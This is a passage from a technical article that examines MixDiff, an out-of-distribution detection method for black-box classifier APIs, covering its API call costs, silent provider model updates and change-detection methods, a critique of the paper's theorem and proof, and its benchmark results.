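| Final score with γ = 2 | −0.33 | −0.89 |

A threshold of −0.60 now flags the train and accepts the bus.

Some blends are less informative. If a blend is seven-eighths bicycle, the model may assign "bicycle" a probability of 0.95 whether the other image is the train or a reference. The base score uses the top probability regardless of class, so the difference is zero, which pulls the average toward zero. If the train's differences at three weights were 0, 0.30 and 0.12, its MixDiff score would be 0.14 and its final score −0.65.

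The references' score is −1.40 for both photographs in the table, so subtracting it raises each photograph's score by 1.40 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The same is true of any two targets with the same predicted class, as long as the references and auxiliary inputs stay fixed. The subtraction matters when one threshold is used for several classes.

Suppose bicycles are harder to recognize in blends. A real bicycle starts at 0.93 and falls to 0.45, while the bicycle references fall to 0.46. Without the subtraction, the real bicycle's final score is −1.83, close to the train's −1.73. With it, the bicycle scores −0.91 and the train −0.33. The references correct for how recognizable each class remains after blending. With fixed auxiliary inputs, this correction requires only one stored number per class.

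### Choosing the reference and auxiliary inputs

Lee and colleagues drew their reference inputs at random from each dataset's labelled training images. An API user would have to collect the reference inputs, which at 15 per class for 20 classes means 300 labelled photographs.

Another version of MixDiff is for users who have ID photographs but no labels. The user sends all the photographs to the model and, for each target, selects as references the M photographs whose class probabilities have the largest dot product with the target's. The dot product is found by multiplying the two probabilities for each class and adding the results. For a target with probabilities (0.93, 0.05, 0.02), a photograph with (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) gets 0.84 and one with (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) gets 0.14.

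The dot product is an imperfect measure of similarity. A photograph with the same probabilities as the target would get 0.87, but one with probabilities (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) would get 0.92. For a confident target, this version tends to select the most confident photographs of the predicted class. The selection also varies between targets, so one stored number per class is no longer enough.

For the auxiliary inputs, Lee and colleagues tested three sources.

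- **In-batch inputs** are the other inputs waiting for a decision. They cost nothing to collect, but some of them may be OOD.
- **Random ID inputs** come from any class on the list, and the user can choose them once and keep them.
- **Other references** belong to the target's predicted class, so a suspected bus is blended only with buses.

When the reference inputs come from the same batch, a photograph's score depends on the other inputs in that batch, so the same photograph could pass in one batch and fail in another. This approach also doesn't work for someone who has only one photograph to check. Fixed auxiliary inputs avoid both problems.

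### Labels, embeddings and text

Lee and colleagues released code with separate scripts for models that return logits, probabilities, labels or embeddings. If the API returns only a label, the user can't compute a base score and instead represents each label as a one-hot vector, with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Averaging these vectors over the blended references gives the share of blended references that received each label.

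For each blend, the user finds the share of blended references that get the same label as the blended target and subtracts that share from one. Suppose 12 of 15 blended bus references get the label "bus" and three get "bicycle". If the blended target gets "bicycle", the difference is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. If it gets "bus", the difference is 0.2. The final score is the average difference over all the blends. Here the references affect the ranking even within a class, because the share subtracted depends on the blended target's label.

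If the API returns embeddings, MixDiff needs only one call per target. The user can blend the embeddings instead of the images and, with a model like CLIP, compute the logits locally from the blended embedding and the stored embeddings of the class phrases.

Text is harder to blend because two words have no meaningful average. Lee and colleagues join two texts and let the model combine them. They tested this on classifiers that sort customers' messages by what the customer wants, using other references of the predicted class as auxiliary inputs. For instance, a bank's classifier might mistake "Where can I renew my passport?" for a question about an expiring card. The user would add a genuine card question, such as "Will you send me a new card automatically?", and compare the result with that for two genuine card questions joined together.

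The auxiliary text can come before the target, after it, or in both positions in separate calls. Without a λ to set, a long auxiliary text may dominate a short target. Joining texts also makes each request longer, and Lee and colleagues note that joining fails when the input becomes too long for the model. Their largest setting had 30 references per class. Using 29 auxiliary texts in both positions takes 58 extra calls for each message.

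### The number of calls

Each blend requires a separate API call. A target takes N × R = 14 × 7 = 98 calls in the tuned setting, plus one for the unblended target. The references for each class take M × N × R = 15 × 98 = 1,470 calls, or 29,400 for 20 classes. If the auxiliary inputs are fixed, the user can make the reference calls in advance and reuse the results for every target.

If the auxiliary inputs are other references of the same class, only 14,700 of these 29,400 calls are necessary. Blending bus A with bus B at a weight of 1/8 gives the same picture as blending B with A at 7/8, and the evenly spaced weights include both.

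With in-batch auxiliary inputs, the user cannot prepare the reference blends in advance, because one of the two images in each blend comes from the incoming batch. Lee and colleagues give the number of blends for a batch of B targets as BNR + BMNR. A batch of 15 needs 1,470 blends for the targets and 22,050 for the references, or 1,568 per target in total. Targets with the same predicted class can share some reference blends, but this method still needs far more blends than fixed auxiliary inputs do.

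Commercial image services usually charge by use. Google Cloud, for example, charges for each image, so every blend costs as much as an ordinary photograph. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a record of commercial APIs' outputs from 2020 to 2022, lists a price of $15 per 10,000 images for Google's image classification. The table applies that price to 10,000 targets and 20 classes, ignoring free allowances and the reuse of blends within a batch. It gives only the rough scale of the cost, since the price is old and the service assigned several labels to each image instead of choosing one.

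| Method | Calls per target | Calls in advance | Cost of 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score alone | 1 | 0 | $15 |
| MixDiff, M = 15, N = 2, R = 1, fixed auxiliary inputs | 3 | 600 | $46 |
| MixDiff, M = 15, N = 14, R = 7, fixed auxiliary inputs | 99 | 29,400 | $1,529 |
| MixDiff, M = 15, N = 14, R = 7, in-batch auxiliary inputs | 1,569 | 0 | $23,535 |

The smallest setting for which Lee and colleagues report an improvement over entropy alone is N = 2 and R = 1, which adds two calls per target. They found a smaller gain with few auxiliary inputs, and suspect that the MixDiff score varies too much between auxiliary inputs to be reliable with only a few.

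The extra calls do not depend on each other, so the user can send them at the same time, and they need not add much delay. If the auxiliary inputs are the same for every class, the user can send the blends with the original photograph, without waiting for the predicted class.

To save money, it makes more sense to run MixDiff only on targets with a high top probability than only on those with a low one. A base score already flags many of the low-probability targets, and checking only those would miss the train with 0.93 for "bus". However, most classifiers give a high top probability to the majority of ordinary inputs, which limits the savings.

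### When the provider changes the model

Reference scores computed in advance are valid only for the model that produced them. If the provider replaces or adjusts that model, the user ends up comparing a target's blends on the new model with the references' blends on the old one.

Suppose an update makes the model more confident about blends. The top probability for the train's blend rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and those for the bus and its references also rise by 0.15. With fresh references, the final scores would not change. With the stored reference value of 0.70, the train's difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15 and its final score falls from −0.33 to −0.63, below the threshold of −0.60, so the detector no longer flags it. An update in the other direction causes false alarms. If the top probability for the real bus's blend falls to 0.50 and the stored value stays at 0.70, the bus scores −0.53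 and the detector flags it.

Such changes can harm any detector with a fixed threshold, including a plain base score. Stored references make the problem worse because γ doubles the error, but references that the user queries again can cancel part of a change that affects targets and references alike. In-batch auxiliary inputs have this advantage because the user must query the references again for every batch.

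Providers change their models without telling users. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, ran the same datasets through commercial APIs for speech, sentiment and facial emotion in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of API and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by seven percentage points on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had started transcribing "four" as "five".

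MixDiff depends on confidence, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether stored references are out of date. Chen and colleagues also used the HAPI records to measure how confidence changed on inputs whose predicted label stayed the same. On recordings of spoken digits, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by an average of 31.7 percentage points from 2020 to 2021, while its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. If confidence in the blends changed as much, stored references with γ = 2 would shift every final score by 0.63, which is more than the 0.56 gap between the train and the bus in the example. The facial emotion services hardly changed.

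In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers, and recorded the log probabilities of the first output token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

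The same monitoring showed that outputs vary even when the model does not change. The log probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated around stable averages over two weeks, since the result can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. A slightly different probability for a re-sent blend does not show that the model has changed, so it is better to compare averages over many blends.

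For MixDiff, such a check could consist of re-sending one blend of each reference, which takes 300 calls for 20 classes, about 1% of the calls needed to recompute all the references. If the average top probability for a class has changed by more than it usually fluctuates, the user can recompute the stored values and reset the threshold. The check could miss a change that affects only other blends, so it makes sense to vary which blends to re-send.

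When the API returns no probabilities, the best inputs for the check are prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's most likely output. To find them, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, where a language model normally repeats its most likely answer, and keep the prompts that produce more than one answer. A slight change in the model can break the tie, so that one of the answers becomes much more common or disappears. They found such prompts on most of the endpoints they tested, and their method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that used only output text.

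A similar check might work for an image classifier that returns only labels. The user could blend an image of a bus with one of a bicycle, adjust λ until the label is about to switch, and re-send blends from either side of that point. However, the 2026 tests covered only language models.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, instead compare an API's answers with those of a local copy of the model. Their test needs only one API call per prompt, but it works only for models whose weights the user can download. Someone with such a copy could also run detectors that need activations, so they would have less use for MixDiff.

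Zhu and colleagues also consider a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper substitute. Recomputing the references would not solve the problem in that case, because the new ones might still come from a different model than the target's blends.

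## Why the comparison might expose a confident error

A MixDiff user may pay for 98 extra calls per photograph, so it matters whether the blends carry information that the first output lacks. Lee and colleagues argue that they do. Their argument has four steps:

1. A confident error rests on features that only resemble those of the predicted class, such as the rows of windows on a train.
2. Mixing in another picture disturbs these features more than it disturbs the real features of the class.
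3. A true member of the class, mixed with the same picture, shows how much change the mixing causes by itself.
4. If the target loses more confidence than that, the prediction is probably wrong.

They support the second step with an experiment and the last with a theorem.

### Confident errors without resemblance

The first step fits a common view of how classifiers react to new classes. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich, 2022) proposes that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, so they miss an OOD photograph that has enough familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confuse new classes with very similar known ones with high confidence. Labeling the train "bus" is an error of this kind.

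Other confident errors don't fit this explanation as well. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that detectors that rely on familiar features keep missing anomalies whose new features the network does not capture. A tram, for example, has much the same doors, windows and seats as a bus. If the network barely registers the rails, it predicts "bus" from features that buses do have, and there is no reason to expect a blend to disturb those features more than it would for a bus.

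*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way a network could lose the rails. Training leaves some features with small weights, which helps to tell the known classes apart but discards information that would separate them from unknown ones. The paper's detector recovers some of that information by using the features both before and after the weights shrink them, which requires access to the model's internals. A blend passes through the same small weights as the original photograph, so sending more blends doesn't avoid the problem.

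Inputs very far from the training data are another exception. The result on scaled-up inputs described earlier, from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), does not require the input to resemble a bus. Blending can even make such an input look more familiar, as a calculation below shows.

### Whether mixing disturbs the wrong features more

Predictions on unfamiliar inputs may plausibly be brittle. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) explains that training constrains a classifier's output only where there are training examples, leaving it unstable elsewhere. It also cites earlier work finding that networks withstand perturbations better near the training data. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) also places overconfident predictions in unstable or ambiguous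 regions, but as the premise of a training method rather than a finding. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured larger changes in confidence on OOD inputs, but the perturbations were tiny and the advantage faded on models with more classes.

Mixup changes an image so much that a half-bus, half-bicycle photograph resembles very little in the training data. Stable predictions near the training data therefore do not guarantee that the model's prediction for the bus will change less under blending than its prediction for the train.

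Lee and colleagues' experiment used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a given class. They ran CLIP on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and collected the out-of-distribution photographs that maximum softmax probability had misclassified as in-distribution. They kept only the classes with at least five such photographs. They then blended each photograph with a random image from a listed class other than the predicted one, and compared the maps before and after blending.

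They did this twice for each photograph, once for the predicted class and once for the true class, which they supplied as an extra phrase. For a photograph of a train that CLIP had labelled "bus", they would measure how much the "bus" and "train" maps each changed. To do this, they rescaled every map to run from zero to one, set values below 0.8 to zero, and added up the absolute differences. The map for the predicted class tended to change more.

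This is reasonable evidence that wrong features are less stable than right ones within the same photograph. Using one photograph for both maps also removes differences such as the size of the object. However, MixDiff compares one class on two photographs, the train and a real bus. The experiment does not show that the "bus" map changes more on the train than on the bus, which the second step of the argument requires. Repeating the measurement on a correctly labelled bus would not help, because the predicted and true classes would be the same, so the gap would be zero by construction. Lee and colleagues show only one example of this comparison between photographs. When they mix a train and a bus with the same picture of a camel, the train's map changes more.

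The rescaling also hides changes in strength. If mixing halved every value in a map, the rescaled map would stay the same, even if the probability of "bus" had fallen sharply. The experiment therefore measures where the evidence for a class lies but not how much of it is left, which MixDiff depends on.

### What a reference can correct for

Comparing the target with reference buses is fair only if a correctly labeled target would respond to mixing as they do. A small grey bus in fog may fade almost completely behind a bright bicycle, while the large, well-lit reference buses remain easy to recognize. The difference is then positive even though the label is correct. A large, bright train mislabeled as a bus can produce the opposite error. Averaging 15 references evens out the differences among them but does not correct for unusual features of the target.

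When the auxiliary inputs are fixed, subtracting the references' score cannot help separate the foggy bus from the train, because it only makes scores comparable between classes. The subtraction is still useful, since Lee and colleagues found that the gain over entropy disappeared without it.

### The theorem

The theoretical case starts from a formula for the score of a blend, in the notation of the previous section, with a for a single auxiliary input. Proposition 1 applies when the model f and the scoring function h are smooth enough to have second derivatives:

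h(f(λx_t + (1 − λ)a)) = h(f(x_t)) + ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ + φ(λ)(λ − 1)²

ω₁ = (λ − 1) (x_t − a)ᵀf′(x_t) h′(f(x_t))

ω₂ = ½(λ − 1)² (x_t − a)ᵀf″(x_t)(x_t − a) h′(f(x_t))

ω₃ = ½(λ − 1)² [(x_t − a)ᵀf′(x_t)]² h″(f(x_t))

This Taylor expansion predicts the score of the blend from the slopes and curvatures at the unblended target. ω₁ is how much the score would change if its slope stayed constant towards the auxiliary input. ω₂ corrects for the curvature of the model, and ω₃ for the curvature of the scoring function. The remaining term becomes negligible as λ approaches one, when the blend is almost entirely target.

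Lee and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data with two features. They drew points from four Gaussian clusters, two ID and two OOD, and trained a logistic regression on the ID clusters. The formula without its last term approximated the scores of the blends reasonably well.

Theorem 1 then considers a linear classifier with two classes, which needs only one logit, f(x) = wᵀx + b. The probability of the first class is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the model predicts the first class when the logit is positive and the second when it is negative. The OOD score is the negative of the top probability.

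The theorem concerns a hard OOD input, which Lee and colleagues define as one that gets the same predicted class as the reference x_m but with higher confidence. For the first class, this means 0 < f(x_m) < f(x_t). The theorem states that there is then an auxiliary input for which

h(f(x_t)) − h(f(x_m)) + Σ [ω_l(x_t, a) − ω_l(x_m, a)] > 0

The sum runs over the three ω terms, so the left-hand side approximates, to second order, the blended target's score minus the blended reference's score. If it is positive, the blended target looks more suspicious than the blended reference, even though the target looked less suspicious before blending.

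Even if the proof were correct, the theorem would guarantee only one auxiliary input that gives a positive difference, whereas MixDiff averages over many. The definition of a hard OOD input also uses only the two logits. A photograph of a real bus meets it if the model labels the photograph more confidently than the reference, so the theorem would give that photograph a positive difference too.

### The exact calculation for a linear model

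For a linear classifier there is no need to approximate, because the logit of a blend is the weighted average of the two logits:

f(λx_t + (1 − λ)a) = λf(x_t) + (1 − λ)f(a)

Write T, R and A for the logits of the target, the reference and the auxiliary input, with T > R > 0. The top probability depends only on how far a logit is from zero. The blended target therefore looks more uncertain than the blended reference if its logit is closer to zero. Since the target's blend always has the higher logit of the two, this happens only if the two blended logits add up to less than zero, which gives the condition

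A < −λ(T + R) / [2(1 − λ)]

Suppose the target has a logit of 3 and the reference a logit of 2, which correspond to "bus" probabilities of 95.3% and 88.1%. With λ = 0.5, the target's score minus the reference's is positive only if the auxiliary input's logit is below −2.5. At −4, the blended logits are −0.5 for the target and −1 for the reference, and the difference in scores is −0.622 + 0.731 = +0.109. At +1, the blended logits are 2 and 1.5, and the difference is −0.063.

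So the exact version of the claim is true, because a sufficiently negative auxiliary input always exists in a linear model, provided its logits have no lower limit. Suppose the second class is "bicycle". With the auxiliary input at −4, the model labels both blends "bicycle", with 62% for the target's blend and 73% for the reference's. The target looks more suspicious because its evidence for "bus" survived better, which made the model less sure of "bicycle". This is the reverse of the argument's second step and has nothing to do with brittle features.

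The positive difference also depends on the weight. The table uses the same logits, 3 and 2, with the seven weights from the tuned setting.

| Weight λ on the target | The auxiliary logit must be below | Difference with the auxiliary input at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −0.36 | +0.005 |
| 1/4 | −0.83 | +0.019 |
| 3/8 | −1.5 | +0.054 |
| 1/2 | −2.5 | +0.109 |
| 5/8 | −4.2 | −0.030 |
| 3/4 | −7.5 | −0.155 |
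| 7/8 | −17.5 | −0.116 |

The seven differences average −0.016. MixDiff averages over all the weights, so an auxiliary input that exposes the target at λ = 0.5 makes the target look slightly more familiar overall. Moving the auxiliary input to −8 raises the average to only +0.005.

If the auxiliary inputs come from the predicted class, A is positive and the difference is negative at every weight. But Lee and colleagues found that MixDiff improved on entropy by about as much with such auxiliary inputs as with others, so the effect in the theorem is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

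By the same formula, if scaling has pushed the logit of an input far from the training data to 30, blending that input equally with the auxiliary input at −4 gives a logit of 13, and the top probability still rounds to 100%. The reference's blend has a top probability of 73%, as before. The difference is −0.27, so MixDiff lowers the OOD score of an input that already looked in-distribution.

### The published proof

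Theorem 1 is about the second-order approximation, and there the claim fails. Let t = T − A, the gap between the logits of the target and the auxiliary input. With logits of 3 and 2 and λ = 0.5, the left-hand side of the theorem's inequality is approximately

−0.0293 − 0.0099t − 0.0049t²

This is negative for every t. Its highest value is about −0.024, so no auxiliary input can satisfy the inequality.

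The approximation breaks down because it extrapolates too far from the slopes and curvatures at the unblended inputs. At A = −4 it gives −0.338, while the exact difference is +0.109. It puts the score of the reference's blend at −0.206, which would mean a top probability of 21%, but with two classes the larger probability can't be below 50%. The top probability falls to 50% as the logit approaches zero, then rises again as the second class becomes more likely. The positive difference comes entirely from this reversal, which an expansion around a confident "bus" prediction leaves out. When the blends stay on the "bus" side, the approximation is close to the exact value, giving −0.069 instead of −0.063 at A = +1.

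The proof's error is in its last step. Its first condition is that the auxiliary input must make the difference between the two ω₁ terms larger than 0.5, the most the unblended scores can differ. At the values above, this requires A to be at least 17.96. Its second condition is that the difference between the ω₃ terms must not be negative, which holds only for A between −0.51 and 2.42. The proof places the first condition's limit between the second's two limits, but here it is far above both, so the conditions cannot both hold. The first condition also requires an auxiliary input that the model assigns to the predicted class with extreme confidence, whereas the exact calculation requires one from the other class.

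Changing λ does not rescue the theorem for confident predictions. Let P(z) be the second-order score of the blend for an input with logit z, let q = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) and let v = (1 − λ)(z − A). For positive z, the slope of P is

P′(z) = −q [ ½(1 − 6q)v² + λ√(1 − 4q) v + λ ]

When the top probability is 85.4% or more, q is at most 1/8. This makes the expression in square brackets positive for every v and every λ between zero and one, so P falls as z rises. If the reference is at least that confident, the target's second-order score is therefore lower than the reference's for any auxiliary input and weight, and the inequality cannot hold.

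The theorem does hold when both top probabilities are below 78.9%, because a sufficiently extreme auxiliary input then makes the expression positive. But those predictions are already uncertain, and the theorem fails for the confident errors that motivated it. Even below 78.9%, the approximation can select the wrong auxiliary inputs. With logits of 1 and 0.5, λ = 0.5 and an auxiliary input at 4, the approximation gives +0.022, but the exact difference is −0.019.

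The version Lee and colleagues published at ECAI, a European AI conference, does not correct the proof. It states Theorem 1 in the same words and refers readers to the longer preprint for the details.

### The extensions to entropy and MaxLogit

Lee and colleagues also state that the theorem holds for entropy and MaxLogit. With two classes, entropy depends only on how far the logit is from zero, just as the top probability does, so the exact condition on the auxiliary input is the same as before. An auxiliary input at −4 gives a difference of +0.081.

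The second-order version for entropy works at logits of 3 and 2, but not at higher confidence. With logits of 4 and 3 and λ = 0.5, the expression becomes

−0.0427 − 0.0131t − 0.0034t²

which is again negative for every t. Those logits correspond to top probabilities of 98.2% and 95.3%, well within the range of an ordinary confident error.

The MaxLogit extension fails for a simpler reason. Its proof uses −f(x) as the score, so the auxiliary logit cancels:

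−[λT + (1 − λ)A] + [λR + (1 − λ)A] = −λ(T − R)

This is positive only if R is greater than T, meaning that the reference has higher confidence than the target, which the proof assumes. But a hard OOD input by definition has higher confidence than the reference, so the theorem does not apply to any of the inputs the extension covers. Lee and colleagues do mention that the auxiliary inputs have no effect in this case.

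The exact form of the extension would work with a more natural version of MaxLogit, in which a two-class model can return the logits f/2 for the first class and −f/2 for the second. The largest logit then falls as f approaches zero and rises again after f changes sign, and the condition on the auxiliary input is the same as for the top probability. At A = −4, the difference is +0.25. The second-order expansion again omits this reversal at zero and gives a negative value.

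### Why the model has to be nonlinear

A more basic limit is that, with a linear model, the comparison cannot distinguish two inputs that have the same logit. Suppose a train and a real bus both have a logit of 3. A blend's logit depends only on the original logit, the auxiliary logit and the weight, so corresponding blends of the train and the bus have the same logit. With an auxiliary logit of −4 and λ = 0.5, both photographs get a difference of +0.109. Their differences also match at every other setting, so the train and the bus always receive the same final score.

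The result extends to any number of classes. If two inputs have the same probabilities, their logits differ only by a constant that is the same for every class. Blending multiplies this constant by λ, and softmax removes it as before. In a linear model, a user who already has all the probabilities therefore learns nothing about the target from its blends.

Blends can still help if the API returns only labels, when the user can't tell the size of the target's logit from the first output. Suppose a target with a logit of 3 keeps the label "bus" when the user blends it equally with an auxiliary input at −2, but becomes "bicycle" with one at −4. The user then learns that the target's logit lies between 2 and 4. These calls recover information missing from the API's output, but the user still can't use them to tell a bus from a train with the same logit.

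MixDiff can also change the ranking of inputs in a linear model, because it applies a different formula to the same logits. In the two-class example with the auxiliary input at −4 and γ = 2, a target at logit 2 gets a final score of −0.88 and one at logit 4 gets −0.52, so the more confident target ranks as more suspicious. This would improve detection if OOD inputs tended to have unusually high logits, and worsen it if ID inputs did. Either way, a user could apply the same formula to the first output without sending the target's blends.

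New information about the target can come only from nonlinearity. In a neural network, two inputs with the same output may have different slopes and curvatures around them, which enter Proposition 1 through f′ and f″. For example, the output may change sharply as the input moves from the train towards a picture of a bicycle, but slowly as it moves from the bus towards that picture. Theorem 1 assumes a linear model, in which f′ is the same everywhere and f″ is zero, so ω₂ vanishes. It therefore excludes the effect that the argument about brittle features depends on.

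Lee and colleagues found some evidence that blends add information in practice. They grouped CIFAR-100 photographs by top probability and compared the MixDiff scores of ID and OOD photographs within each group. The OOD photographs had clearly higher scores on average, although MSP barely separated the two. But photographs with the same top probability can differ in how the remaining probability is spread, and a linear model would then give different outputs for their blends. Grouping by the full set of probabilities would be a stricter test.

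The results with embeddings suggest that nonlinearity may account for little of the improvement. Blending CLIP's embeddings gave an average AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 89.9% for blending photographs when the model returned probabilities and 89.1% for entropy alone. CLIP's logits are a linear function of the embedding, except that the embedding is first rescaled to a length of one. If the user also rescales the blended embedding, its logits depend slightly on how similar the target is to the auxiliary input. Otherwise, the whole improvement must come from applying a better formula to the original logits. Blending photographs did no better, so the image network's response to mixed pictures may have contributed very little.

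A user can check this on their own data. They average the logarithms of the probabilities for the target and the auxiliary input, with weights λ and 1 − λ, and then apply softmax. The result is the output that a linear model would give for the blend. For example, suppose the target has probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 for bus, car and bicycle, and a picture of a bicycle has 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. At λ = 0.5, the prediction for the blend is 0.436, 0.124 and 0.440.

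In the worked example of the previous section, the top probability fell to 0.40 for the train's blend and 0.68 for the bus's. If both photographs had started with the three probabilities above, a linear model would have given 0.44 for each, and the gap between 0.40 and 0.68 would be due entirely to nonlinearity. Computing MixDiff from these linear predictions takes only one call per photograph, and the target needs no blends. If this version detects OOD inputs as well as the original, the 98 extra calls are not worth making.

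## What the MixDiff experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested MixDiff in 2024 on photographs and on customers' messages. On the standard benchmarks, adding MixDiff to a base score raised the average AUROC by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Other results in the same paper make it less clear that the gain comes from correcting overconfidence, or that a user would notice it.

### The benchmarks

The experiments on photographs used CLIP ViT-B/32, which Lee and colleagues ran on their own hardware. They simulated restricted access by giving the detector only the logits, the probabilities or the labels. They did not use a commercial API, so the tests don't cover rounded probabilities, shortened lists or unannounced updates.

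The MixDiff experiments used five benchmarks made from collections of small photographs. In each benchmark, CLIP's list contains only some of the classes, and photographs of the other classes serve as OOD inputs.

| Benchmark | Classes on the list (ID) | Missing classes (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 6 | The other 4 |
| CIFAR100 | 20 | The other 80 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 kinds of vehicle | 10 kinds of animal |
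| CIFAR+50 | The same 4 | 50 kinds of animal |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | The other 180 |

The two CIFAR+ benchmarks are easy because the detector only has to separate vehicles from animals, and entropy alone reaches 96.8% on both. CIFAR100 is harder, and entropy reaches only 79.9%. Each list takes 20 consecutive classes in alphabetical order, so it can separate similar classes. A list of the first 20 would include "bus" and "boy" but not "train" or "girl".

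Lee and colleagues repeated each test with five different choices of ID classes, except CIFAR+50, which has only one. They tuned the settings once, on Caltech101, and did not adjust them to the benchmarks. This is fair because a real user would not know the OOD inputs in advance. The reference inputs were less realistic because they came from the training part of the same dataset as the ID test photographs. They therefore matched the test photographs in size, style and labelling, which a user's own collection might not.

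### Average accuracy

The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five benchmarks.

| The model returns | Base score | Without MixDiff | With MixDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | MSP | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| Logits | Entropy | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| Logits | MCM | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Logits | MaxLogit | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Logits | Energy | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Probabilities | MSP | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| Probabilities | Entropy | 89.1% | 89.9% |

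An increase from 89.1% to 90.0% means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one OOD and one ID photograph, the detector ranks 900 correctly instead of 891. The gain is small, but with logits, all five base scores improved on all five benchmarks.

Results often vary by two or three points between sets of ID classes, which is more than MixDiff adds. Much of this variation arises because some sets are harder than others, with or without MixDiff. Lee and colleagues therefore compared results with and without MixDiff on the same sets, though they used at most five sets per benchmark and a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. MixDiff improved the results in all 25 comparisons, which is more convincing than any single significance test, even though the comparisons share many of the same photographs.

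The results with probabilities are probably the most relevant to API users. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which looked at what commercial APIs return, treats access to probabilities but not logits as the realistic black-box setting. MCM can be computed from full probabilities, as shown earlier, so a user in this setting can get 89.6% from a single call. Lee and colleagues point out that MixDiff with entropy beats this, at 89.9%, but they treat MCM as needing logits. For this user, the advantage over the best simple score is 0.3 points, not 0.8. Adding MixDiff to MCM should give the user the full 90.4% if they average the logarithms of the references' probabilities.

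Some of the competing methods need training. CLIP+CAC, which trains on the ID classes, averaged 89.9%, slightly less than MixDiff with MCM, but scored higher on the two hardest benchmarks, with 83.5% against 81.4% on CIFAR100 and 84.6% against 83.9% on TinyImageNet. ZOC trains a generator that takes a photograph and outputs names for classes that might be missing from the list. Adding MixDiff raised ZOC's average from 90.3% to 90.9%, but this test used only 200 photographs per list, and Lee and colleagues tuned the settings separately on each benchmark.

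When the model returned only labels, MixDiff's AUROC was 63.2% with random ID photographs as auxiliary inputs and 58.4% with other references of the predicted class, compared with 49.8% for random scores. The labels of blends therefore carry some information, but far less than one top probability, which gives 87.5% from a single call. The choice of auxiliary inputs probably matters more here because the user learns something only when blending changes the label. A suspected bus blended with real buses will usually keep the label "bus", whether or not it is one, while blending it with a picture from another class is more likely to change the label.

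### False alarms

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a user has to choose one. Lee and colleagues report FPR95 only for CIFAR100. They count OOD photographs as the positives, so the figures below are the percentage of ID photographs wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Base score | Without MixDiff | With MixDiff |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Entropy | 58.8% | 58.4% |
| MaxLogit | 62.3% | 62.5% |
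| Energy | 65.4% | 65.9% |

With entropy, false alarms on 1,000 ID photographs would fall from 588 to 584, but this would require at least 98,000 extra calls. MaxLogit and energy became slightly worse, and ZOC's false-positive rate rose from 64.0% to 65.2%. All these changes are small compared with the variation between lists, which is about four or five points for most scores.

On the same photographs, MixDiff raised MSP's AUROC from 78.2% to 80.1%. AUROC and FPR95 can disagree because they depend on different photographs. FPR95 is measured at a threshold low enough to catch all but the 5% of OOD photographs that look most familiar, so it depends heavily on the most confident errors. MixDiff was designed to expose these errors. If it raised their scores well above those of ID photographs, false alarms would fall sharply. They hardly fall, so either MixDiff barely raises these scores or it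 also raises those of many ID photographs, and most of the gain in AUROC must come from less extreme cases.

Smoothed score distributions in the paper's appendix are more favourable, with the share of ID photographs above the threshold falling from 65.6% to 62.8% for entropy and from 68.4% to 64.5% for energy. Even then, a threshold that catches 95% of OOD photographs also flags most ID photographs.

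### What the references contribute

To find out which parts of MixDiff matter, Lee and colleagues removed them one at a time, with entropy as the score and a model that returns probabilities. One version added the scores of the target's blends without subtracting those of the references. Another kept the subtraction but took the references from random classes instead of the predicted class.

| Version | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Average |
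|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 89.9% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 89.1% |
| Full MixDiff | 91.1% | 80.9% | 82.9% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| No references | 89.4% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| References from random classes | 89.5% | 79.6% | 81.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 89.0% |

Both changes eliminate the average gain. This makes sense because references from random classes give roughly the same score whatever the target, and subtracting the same number from every target's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

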